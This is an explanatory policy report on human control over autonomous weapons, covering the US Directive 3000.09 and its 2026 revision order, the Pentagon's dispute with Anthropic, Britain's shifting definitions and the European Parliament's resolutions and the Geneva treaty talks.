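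### What is known about completed reviews

Very little is public about which weapons have gone through the senior review. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The review became more relevant in 2023 with Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones. Replicator could speed up decisions on lethal autonomy, according to an Associated Press report by Bajak (2023), *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

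The silence could mean that the department has approved weapons in secret, that few weapons have needed approval because most fit an exemption, or that developers describe their weapons as semi-autonomous. These possibilities have very different implications for human control, and nobody outside the government can tell which are true.

Congress has passed three laws that require the department to report to it on autonomous weapons, so the defence committees may know a good deal that the public does not. The law for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to notify the committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the change. The 2025 law requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 law requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the review.

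In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, reported that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects it examined included software for recognising targets. The directive requires AI in weapons to meet the department's ethical principles for AI, so weak compliance with the guidelines makes the department's assurances about the senior review less convincing, though it does not establish that anyone skipped a review.

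### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring companies that supply AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Lawful uses include putting a model in a weapon that selects its own targets, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 provides a way to approve them.

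The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude when the company rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's condition on weapons was stricter than the government's rules, under which three senior officials could approve such weapons. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

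Anthropic challenged two parallel designations, made under different laws, in court. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, writes that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. As of mid-November, the appeals ruling stood.

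The rulings concern the government's power over a supplier and the supplier's right to criticise it. Neither court decided how much control a person must have over a weapon. The rulings still affect that question indirectly, because a contract is one of the few ways a company can set a stricter limit than the department's policy, and other suppliers have now seen how a company can be harmed for setting one.

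### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gives the defence secretary, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy on AI.

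That policy requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but the AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. A person who watches an autonomous weapon and can stop it could meet that definition without approving any targets. On a loose reading, so could an officer who corrects the system after a bad attack.

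The memorandum does not direct the department to abolish the senior review or the standard of human judgment. The department could comply by adding rules for new kinds of AI, or by speeding up or weakening approvals. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises government contractors, thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

The memorandum also bears on the Anthropic dispute. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, block, disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on. Crowell & Moring describes the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. The text is somewhat narrower, applying to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, and agencies may grant exceptions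 for up to a year. But a company that keeps insisting on a ban on autonomous weapons could well fit that description.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops, protect civilians in countries that host US forces, and stop enemies from manipulating weapons to cause such incidents. He also asked whether the department had assessed the risk that an enemy would use an accident to turn an ally against American bases, and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. Finally, he asked whether the department's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June. He had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS that month.

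His concern about friendly fire has a basis in the Patriot shootings, and 90 days is short for rewriting a policy that has to cover everything from ship defence to drone swarms. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and has since left, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress could do more by writing into law the human role in decisions about force. Republican senator Mike Rounds worried that any policy could be out of date in six months.

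The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of 5 December 2026, the latest known version was still the one from January 2023. The department may have missed the deadline or changed the directive without publishing the change. By law, it must tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public.

### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own set of rules on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Most of the rules came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The rules also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep people in authority over lethal force, which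 O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

The draft would make the directive's senior review a legal requirement, so the department could no longer abolish it on its own. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also sets more specific conditions than the directive does. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, get enough data to monitor it, and step in or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control.

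These conditions amount to a human on the loop, since supervision does not require approving each target. They could still be hard to meet for the weapons that armies most want. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where communications are poor or absent. Nobody can supervise a drone that has no communications link. A strict reading of the Senate's draft would rule out many such weapons, while a looser one might accept supervision up to the moment of launch. The effect would depend heavily on the final wording and how the department interprets it.

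Two other provisions would help investigators. Weapons would have to record the data and logic they used to select targets, which might finally show whether a person or a program chose a target. The department would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which would check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

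According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which would hold software like Maven to the same standard as weapons. NOTUS points out that the text does not describe what that judgment would involve in planning. The draft more clearly prohibits using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, would tell the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it much more freedom. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the House for not strengthening the requirements for human control. Supporters were still calling for tighter rules in October, including in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

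A later text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a version that the two chambers have negotiated. Its parts on procurement and research include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and a limit on reducing the Reaper fleet, but no section title in those parts mentions human judgment or Directive 3000.09.

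This is weak evidence that the Senate's rules are gone, because Congress put its two most recent requirements about the directive in the general provisions of the defence laws, not in the sections on procurement and research. As of 8 December 2026, it was unclear whether the Senate's rules had survived the negotiations.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While these rules were under discussion, the department began planning a headquarters to buy and deploy drones and other robotic weapons faster. Hegseth was promoting the idea to Congress by April, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The Senate committee included a similar command in its June draft. Liang describes the command as mandatory, but Inside Unmanned Systems and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous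 Systems* describe it as optional.

Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have some of the powers of an armed service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wanted soldiers, engineers and companies to improve weapons together in quick cycles, citing Ukraine as the model. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command.

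*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set the timetable. The team is to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by 31 December, and the department is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs a law, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

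Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command, as it does to every part of the department. The directive divides duties between the organisations that develop weapons, which must test them and arrange legal reviews, and the commands that use them. A command with powers like those of a service could both develop and use weapons. Special Operations Command already does, and the directive names it among the developers. A revised directive could explicitly give the new command the same duties.

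Frequent updates would also strain the approval process. If a software update substantially changes an autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets beyond what officials approved, the weapon needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. Ukrainian and Russian engineers sometimes change their drones within weeks. The department could meet that pace by approving a range of changes in advance and testing each update that falls within that range, or by using waivers. The mission statement in the November memo covers building uncrewed weapons quickly and cheaply but does not mention human judgment.

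## The British commitment to human control, 2011 to 2026

British ministers promised in 2013 that people would always control the country's weapons, which went further than the American directive. The commitment was weaker than it sounded, because the Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous weapon as a machine far more advanced than anything engineers could then build. In 2022 the ministry adopted a different standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", and by 2026 a minister was talking openly about taking people out of the loop. These commitments are policy, so the government can change them without passing a law.

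### An "absolute guarantee", 2011 to 2017

In March 2011, when British crews had been flying armed Reapers over Afghanistan for about three years, the Ministry of Defence published Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 on unmanned aircraft. According to the note, the ministry "currently has no intention to develop systems that operate without human intervention" in the command of weapons. This was a statement of current plans and did not prohibit such systems. The ministry wanted more automation where that would make weapons more effective, and it expected that it would take a good deal of work to show how a weapon that made its own decisions could operate legally.

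Ministers went further in 2013. In March Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In June Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, called this "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority" in the House of Commons. But ministers also acknowledged that a few naval defensive systems could run automatically, with sailors setting the limits, so "human control" as they used the term did not mean that a person approved every shot. One such system is Phalanx, a gun that the parliamentary research office POST lists among those Britain operates.

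The ministry's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft repeated Burt's guarantee almost word for word. According to The Verge Today, it also stated that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". Mark Lancaster, then armed forces minister, said it was "absolutely right that our weapons are operated by real people".

### A machine that understands intent

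The promise about autonomous weapons depended on an unusual definition, used in both the 2011 note and the 2017 doctrine. An autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It would work out its commander's aim, study its surroundings and choose among several courses of action. An automated system followed programmed rules, so anyone who knew the rules could predict what it would do.

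The Ukrainian Saker Scout drone shows how much this definition left out. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that the drone uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry. Suppose the British Army sent a similar drone to search a valley for tanks, with no pilot watching. The drone would be an autonomous weapon under the US directive because it selects its own targets. Under the old British definition, it would probably be only automated, since it compares camera images with a list and doesn't understand why the commander wants the tanks destroyed.

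Under Britain's definition, a machine counted as autonomous only if it could take an order such as "keep the enemy from crossing the river tonight" and decide for itself whether to attack the tanks, destroy the bridge or wait. It would also have to understand that a column of refugees on the bridge changes the situation. Under the 2011 note, a system that followed a set of rules logically but lacked human-level understanding of a situation was only automated, however autonomous it looked. Nobody could build a weapon with that understanding in 2011, so a promise not to build one did not rule out any weapon Britain could have built at the time.

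The definition fitted modern software badly in another way. A recognition program that has learned from thousands of pictures does not follow rules that an officer can read, and nobody can fully predict its mistakes. Such a program was arguably neither automated nor autonomous in the British sense. By 2026, AI agents could take a general instruction and plan their own steps, so the old definition would rule out more than it did in 2011, though it would still allow the drone that hunts tanks.

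In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI said the definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked the government to change it. The government replied that it had no plans to do so.

### From control to involvement

The Ministry of Defence changed its approach in June 2022. Its paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) does not rule out AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". This involvement can be real-time supervision or control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters", for example when an officer decides where a drone may search, for how long and for what. In an annex, the ministry opposes weapons that would operate "without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

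"Involvement" is weaker than "control", because people can take part in a process without being able to stop it. But the new wording covers weapons that the old definition left out, since it applies to any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, whether or not the weapon understands anything.

| Weapon | US directive | British definition, 2011 and 2017 | Does the 2022 requirement apply? |
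|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper firing a Hellfire at a truck its crew has chosen | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | No, because people select the target |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, with supervision | Automated | Yes |
| Drone searching a valley for tanks by itself | Autonomous | Probably automated | Yes |
| Machine told only to prevent a river crossing | Autonomous | Autonomous | Yes |

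The change was evident in Parliament in 2023. Ministers had used the word "always" unprompted ten years earlier, but when an MP asked defence minister James Cartlidge whether weapons should "always be subject to direct human control", he replied with the 2022 wording, Forces News reported.

The government kept its old promise about fully autonomous weapons, which had excluded only weapons nobody could build, but gave it a new meaning. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, quoted by the Financial Times, it said that Britain did not have such weapons and had no intention of developing them, and that no state should develop or deploy them. It defined them as weapons that operate "without context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. This definition is circular because the ministry decides what involvement is appropriate. A weapon that hunts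 tanks by itself is not "fully autonomous" if the ministry considers the human involvement appropriate.

### The Lords inquiry of 2023

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023, chaired by the crossbench peer Lord Lisvane. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, appeared that December. The committee supported the government's wish to be ambitious, safe and responsible but concluded that "aspiration has not lived up to reality".

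One of the committee's main criticisms was that the government now had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. It thought Britain could hardly make policy on these weapons, or negotiate about them, without defining them. It suggested a definition close to the American one, based on whether a weapon can identify, select and engage targets without further interaction with an operator. It also wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly in selecting and attacking targets, and more opportunity for Parliament to examine the policy.

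The UK government published its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* in February 2024. It called the committee's analysis "thorough and thought-provoking" and pointed to the 2022 paper as the basis of its approach, but declined to adopt a definition. The ministry had told the inquiry that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The government also maintained that the existing law of war was enough to regulate these weapons.

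The worry that a definition will become outdated is reasonable for one that names a technology, but much weaker for the committee's suggestion, which describes what a weapon does. Such a definition would have covered the Harpy in the early 1990s and would cover the Saker Scout now. The government may have had a better reason that it did not emphasise, which is that once it has a definition, anyone can ask which British weapons meet it.

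### The case for flexibility, and the missing test

The Ministry of Defence argues for flexibility with the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so a crew that detects it 35 kilometres away has about 20 seconds before impact. The ship may need a system that detects the threat and opens fire faster than anyone can react, and it could be sunk if a person had to supervise every shot live.

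The ministry also thinks that limits written early in a project would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compares AI to electricity. The planners of a large electrical system do not begin by debating whether electricity makes it unsafe, because engineers deal with safety in the system's design, manufacture and use. The comparison works for a program that schedules aircraft repairs, but it works badly for a weapon because AI, unlike electricity, could choose what to attack.

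The paper makes teams of people and machines the default and does not treat autonomy as an end in itself. It says that weapons can gain much of the speed and accuracy they need without taking over "problematic levels of discretion or judgement". But it leaves the level of human control to be decided case by case.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that nobody has stated the test for those decisions. Its managing director, Richard Moyes, sits on the ministry's AI ethics panel. Another campaign group, Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims were "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

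That is too harsh, since the phrase does exclude a weapon that nobody supervises or limits, but it gives little guidance on less extreme cases. Suppose an officer lets a drone search a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours and attack any tank it recognises. The officer has set the operational parameters, which is one of the two forms of control the paper mentions. But a car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour crosses the square in about eleven minutes, so the traffic could change completely ten times in two hours. The officer cannot tell from the phrase whether two hours is too long, or whether someone has to look at the square again after the first hour.

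The example of the ship supports only an exception for defence against incoming missiles. Published limits on time and area would distinguish the two cases, but neither British policy nor the American directive contains them. The ministry could set such limits when it reviews the legality of each new weapon, but it does not normally publish the results of these reviews.

### Involvement over a weapon's whole life

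British officials and defence researchers have tried to explain what human involvement consists of. *Human Machine Touchpoints*, a paper Britain submitted to the United Nations talks in 2018, described control as something people exercise throughout a weapon's development and the planning of an attack. Engineers decide what the weapon can recognise. Testers find out where it fails, and lawyers review it. Commanders write the rules of engagement and choose the area, and an operator may then supervise the attack.

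This approach has real strengths because it also covers decisions made long before an attack. When Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in 2003, the decisive mistakes included the design of the automatic mode and the training of the crews. A rule covering only the last few seconds before firing would not have addressed those mistakes.

It also creates a risk that people may treat involvement early in a weapon's life as a substitute for a decision during the attack. An engineer who trained the recognition software two years ago cannot know that a family has just climbed into the targeted truck. Careful design makes such mistakes rarer, but the law requires the people who carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target at the time.

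In December 2025, members of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel warned that AI could reduce people's chances to influence what a system does, according to the *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). They wanted the ministry to establish ways for people to disagree with the machine. Alex Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told the panel that wrong advice from targeting software does harm only if somebody believes and acts on it. Protection therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the advice. Panel members added that software used well before the targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. They said doctrine might require a record of each AI system that contributed to the decision and of how people checked it.

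Such a record would have been useful after the school strike in Minab. It is also needed because the 2022 requirement covers weapons, not software that only recommends a target. The ministry's broader ethical principles apply to that software, but they contain no equally specific promise about who selects the target.

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the 2022 policy into internal rules with *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive for the people who develop and use AI across the armed forces. The directive describes the policy's aim as AI that is "both effective and aligned to the UK's democratic values". That aim does not specify who chooses a target, so the 2022 sentence still matters most for weapons. Each large part of the ministry also has a senior officer responsible for AI ethics. The ministry's report on these officers' work, *Laying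 the Groundwork* (2025), assesses how far it has put responsible AI into practice and still relies on the five ethical principles of 2022.

### Carns and the February review

In late May 2026, after a drone industry summit in Riga, Al Carns, the armed forces minister and a former Royal Marine, told the Financial Times, "I always say there must be a human in the loop." But he wanted "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because Britain's enemies would not care about keeping one in. He pointed out that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

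Carns insisted that his views fitted existing policy, and he was mostly right. The 2022 paper does not require that people always choose the targets, although the newspaper described ministers as re-examining such a constraint and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering lifting one. The paper accepts limits set in advance as a form of human control and states that live supervision is not always necessary. Carns's first sentence was stricter than the policy, and his second described something the policy already allows.

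However, the newspaper reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. This would depart from the 2022 paper, which requires some appropriate form of human involvement in every weapon that selects and attacks targets. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that removing people from these decisions could put heavy pressure on the law on responsibility and the protection of civilians. Legal experts also said that no specific British commitment explicitly bans their removal.

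A recent accident showed how limits set in advance can fail. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones aimed at an oil facility in Russia hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials said the Latvian military was discussing a theory that the drones, perhaps affected by jamming, had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the drones hit the kind of target people had chosen, but in the wrong place. An officer who confines a weapon to an area relies on its navigation, which jamming often disrupts.

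The government review that the article also mentioned is the Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), which opened on 20 February and gave companies and others three weeks to send evidence. It concentrates on safety and operating rules for developing, testing, manufacturing and deploying these systems. It does not mention human control over targeting, so it does not show that the ministry was already rewriting its position on the subject.

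The review could still affect the rule on human involvement. The ministry wanted regulation that is "as permissive and simple as possible" and invited examples of any other policy that adds time or cost, so a company could have named it. The document also defines autonomous systems as ones that sense, decide and act "with some degree of independent decision making", whereas the ministry once used the word only for machines that understood their commander's intentions. The new definition covers Phalanx and, arguably, a missile that picks its target after launch.

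In July Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Cartlidge, now the opposition's defence spokesman, that the ministry wanted to ease the burden on industry. The UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told* reports that a bill before Parliament would also help the ministry test drones under special rules. Carns had already left his post on 11 June, according to the UK Government's *Alistair Carns* page.

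### Armed drones for Apache crews

The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published that summer, committed far more money to autonomous weapons, with more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years. It gives £220 million to Project NYX, which will build armed drones to fly beside the army's Apache attack helicopters. Up to 24 should be operational by 2030, according to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*. Their tasks include reconnaissance, precision strikes and electronic warfare.

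The Ministry of Defence chose four of the seven companies from an earlier stage of its Apache support drone project to develop designs: Anduril, BAE Systems, Tekever and Thales. It planned to choose up to two of them in autumn 2026 to build prototypes. The ministry's *British-based firms lead the way for Apache helicopter support drones* describes the drones as "fully autonomous" and says Apache pilots will use their information without having to control them directly. It also promises that a human will continue to make "all decisions which result in the use of weapons".

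In its submission to the United Nations, the government said Britain would never develop "fully autonomous" weapons, but its announcement uses the same phrase to advertise one. The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because the announcement seems to be about flying and the submission about attacking. But using the same phrase in both makes the promise harder for outsiders to check.

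The promise about NYX is stricter than the 2022 policy if it means that a person approves each target. It could also mean only that a person makes a decision that results in the use of weapons, as a commander does by sending a drone into an area with permission to attack any tank. The ministry could make the meaning clear by stating whether the drone can fire at a target that no person has seen.

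Human control also depends on who gives the approval. An Apache's two crew members already have to fly the helicopter, operate its weapons and avoid being shot down. If they must also judge what several drones have found, they will have little time for each picture. An operator on the ground would have more time but would need a link that survives jamming.

Other parts of the plan aim to speed up the same decisions. The Ministry of Defence is spending £1.8 billion on a Digital Targeting Web, a network that connects sensors, the people who decide and weapons. A new group called Taskforce RAID has £100 million for rapid AI projects, including swarms of uncrewed systems. The targeting web keeps "deciders" as a separate part, which suggests that people will still have a role, though a faster network leaves each of them less time. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November by RUSI,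 a London defence research institute, lists trust among the things the network's success will depend on.

### The policy in December 2026

The 2022 wording still appears to be in force, but a replacement is coming. The Ministry of Defence told its ethics panel in December 2025 that it was thinking about refreshing its approach to AI because technology and the threats to Britain had changed. In March 2026 the official page for the ministry's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* carried no notice of withdrawal. The investment plan later promised a new strategic approach to AI and "clear policy frameworks" for its dependable and responsible use. No replacement was known to have been published by 5 December.

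A change of government probably slowed the work. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) notes that Britain had three defence secretaries in one summer (John Healey, Dan Jarvis and Wes Streeting) and that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Burnham has moved quickly on military AI itself. On 24 August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) want the new government to require testing and be more open about how the forces use these systems.

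Under the current policy, the ministry promises that people will be appropriately involved in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, and that humans will remain responsible. The policy permits a weapon to choose and attack a target that no person has seen, provided that someone has set suitable limits and the weapon passes its legal review. It does not require an operator to approve each attack or to be able to call one off. Remote-controlled weapons such as the Reaper meet a higher standard in practice because a person has to fire them, but the 2022 paper would not stop the ministry from replacing them with weapons that can fire without a person.

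The government's most recent statement gives little sign of what the new wording will be. On 12 October an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. In its reply of 20 October, published in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), the government promised "safe, legal and ethical" use and listed the international efforts Britain supports, but did not mention human control or human involvement.

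## The European Parliament's resolutions and the Geneva treaty talks, 2014 to 2026

The European Parliament has asked for stricter limits on autonomous weapons than either the United States or Britain accepts, but its resolutions are only requests to the governments of EU member states. Those governments control their own armed forces and set the Union's foreign policy, mostly by unanimous agreement. Even the EU's AI Act of 2024, a binding law that the Parliament helped to write, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

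The Parliament has more power over money. It writes the rules for EU defence programmes together with the member states' governments, and since 2021 those rules have barred EU funding for certain autonomous weapons. The Parliament has also pressed governments to limit such weapons by treaty, in talks in Geneva that began in 2014 and will now continue until 2028.

### Resolutions from 2014 to 2021

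On 27 February 2014 the Parliament passed a resolution on armed drones by 534 votes to 49, with 84 abstentions. Members were mainly responding to American strikes in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen. They asked EU governments to oppose unlawful targeted killings and agree on a common policy, but they did not call for a ban on drones that a person flies and fires. PAX's *European parliament for killer robot ban* notes that they did call for a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

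The Parliament returned to the subject twice in 2018. In July it called for urgent talks on banning "weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force", by 390 votes to 103 with 110 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. On 12 September it passed a resolution devoted to autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The resolution's main request was for a common EU position guaranteeing "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems", both before and during deployment (Conn 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*).

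The mention of deployment rules out the argument that careful design and testing provide enough control. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) also sets a demanding standard, defining a lethal autonomous weapon as one without meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. An officer who picks a valley and lets a drone attack any tank in it has not clearly controlled the choice of each tank. But members did not define "meaningful", so a government could still argue that choosing the valley was enough.

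The Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, had proposed a much narrower definition. In their *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Gahler, Preda and colleagues counted a weapon as autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to rewrite its own logic, disregard its original task and change its rules of engagement without human involvement. Armies seem unlikely to buy such a weapon, and like the old British definition, this one would have excluded nearly everything that engineers could build. They also treated control as meaningful if an operator could change the weapon's task or end an attack, which requires only a human on the loop, and warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could make Europe lose its technological edge. The group then joined five others in tabling the compromise that passed, which used the broader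 definition.

The European Parliament's resolutions never targeted remote-controlled weapons. The European Science-Media Hub's *Debate on killer robots* (2019) reports the Parliament's position that remotely operated systems are not lethal autonomous weapons. The same sentence also exempts "automated" systems, but it does not explain how they differ from autonomous ones.

In January 2021 the Parliament passed a resolution on civil and military uses of AI by a smaller majority, 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions. The resolution covered so many other subjects that the vote is a poor measure of opinion on weapons. According to Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI*, members wanted armies to use lethal autonomous weapons only as a last resort, and considered them lawful only under strict human control, with a person able to take over at any time.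 They also repeated the call for a ban. The ban and the last-resort rule are consistent only if the ban covers weapons that nobody can control and the rule covers the rest. A person needs a working link to take over, so a drone that keeps searching while jammed would not meet the requirement for human control.

EU governments did not dispute the principle. *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the Union's 2018 position that humans must make the decisions on lethal force and control the weapons they use. The governments have been less united on whether to put this in a treaty.

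### The rule on EU defence money

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research institutes from several member states to develop military technology together. Its initial budget was about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. While governments and the Parliament were negotiating its rules, Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) demanded that none of the money go to research on autonomous weapons. The September 2018 resolution supported a restriction, and the regulation that set up the fund included one.

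The regulation excludes projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". So a weapon is ineligible only if it attacks people and is designed so that nobody can control whom it selects and attacks. The fund may still pay for early warning systems and for countermeasures that serve defensive purposes. It also cannot support anything whose use, development or production international law prohibits.

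Suppose two groups of companies each propose a tracked robot with a machine gun to guard a road. In the first design, software spots people and keeps the gun pointed at them, but the gun cannot fire until an operator has looked at the picture and approved the shot. The second robot has no radio. Soldiers leave it beside the road, and its software decides which passers-by are enemy fighters and shoots them. The fund could pay for the first robot but not the second.

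A robot that can be switched between the two modes is harder to classify. On a literal reading, the project qualifies because the operator has a possibility of control, even if the army that buys the robot leaves it in automatic mode. A stricter assessor could argue that automatic mode removes that possibility. Applicants assess the ethics of their own projects before the European Commission screens the proposals, so whether a project qualifies may depend on how frankly the company describes the switch.

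The phrase "strikes against humans" is also unclear. If it refers to the weapon's intended target, a drone that hunts tanks by itself would be eligible, even though the tanks may have crews inside. The American exemption for weapons that fire only at "equipment" has the same weakness.

AGILE, the EU's 2026 programme for getting new defence technology into use quickly, contains a matching clause. Neither rule stops a member state from developing an excluded weapon with its own money. The defence fund spends roughly €1 billion a year, while EU governments spent more than €300 billion on defence in 2024.

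### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" in the EU regulation comes from Article 36, the British campaign group that later complained about the missing test in the Ministry of Defence's policy. In April 2013, when ministers were promising that British weapons would always be under human control, the group asked in a paper what that control consisted of. The group wanted international law to require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

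"Meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only. Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, is not controlling the weapon in any sense that matters. In later papers it listed what a person needs:

- technology that behaves predictably and that its users understand
- accurate information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings
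- time to judge, and a chance to step in
- a system for holding people responsible

By this list, the ground commander at Uruzgan lacked meaningful control even though people had made every decision, because the drone crew had given him a false picture of the convoy. In that respect the standard is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, but it can also be more lenient. An officer who knows exactly how a weapon behaves and sends it for ten minutes into a stretch of sea with no civilian ships might meet all four conditions without approving each target. Meaningful human control is therefore not the same as full control by an operator, although some of its supporters want it to be.

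### A definition by consensus

The 2018 resolution was aimed at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They held their first informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons over four days in May 2014. Some delegations found the idea of meaningful human control useful, while others thought it needed more work. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017.

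According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the convention's members asked the group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text, and delegates revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

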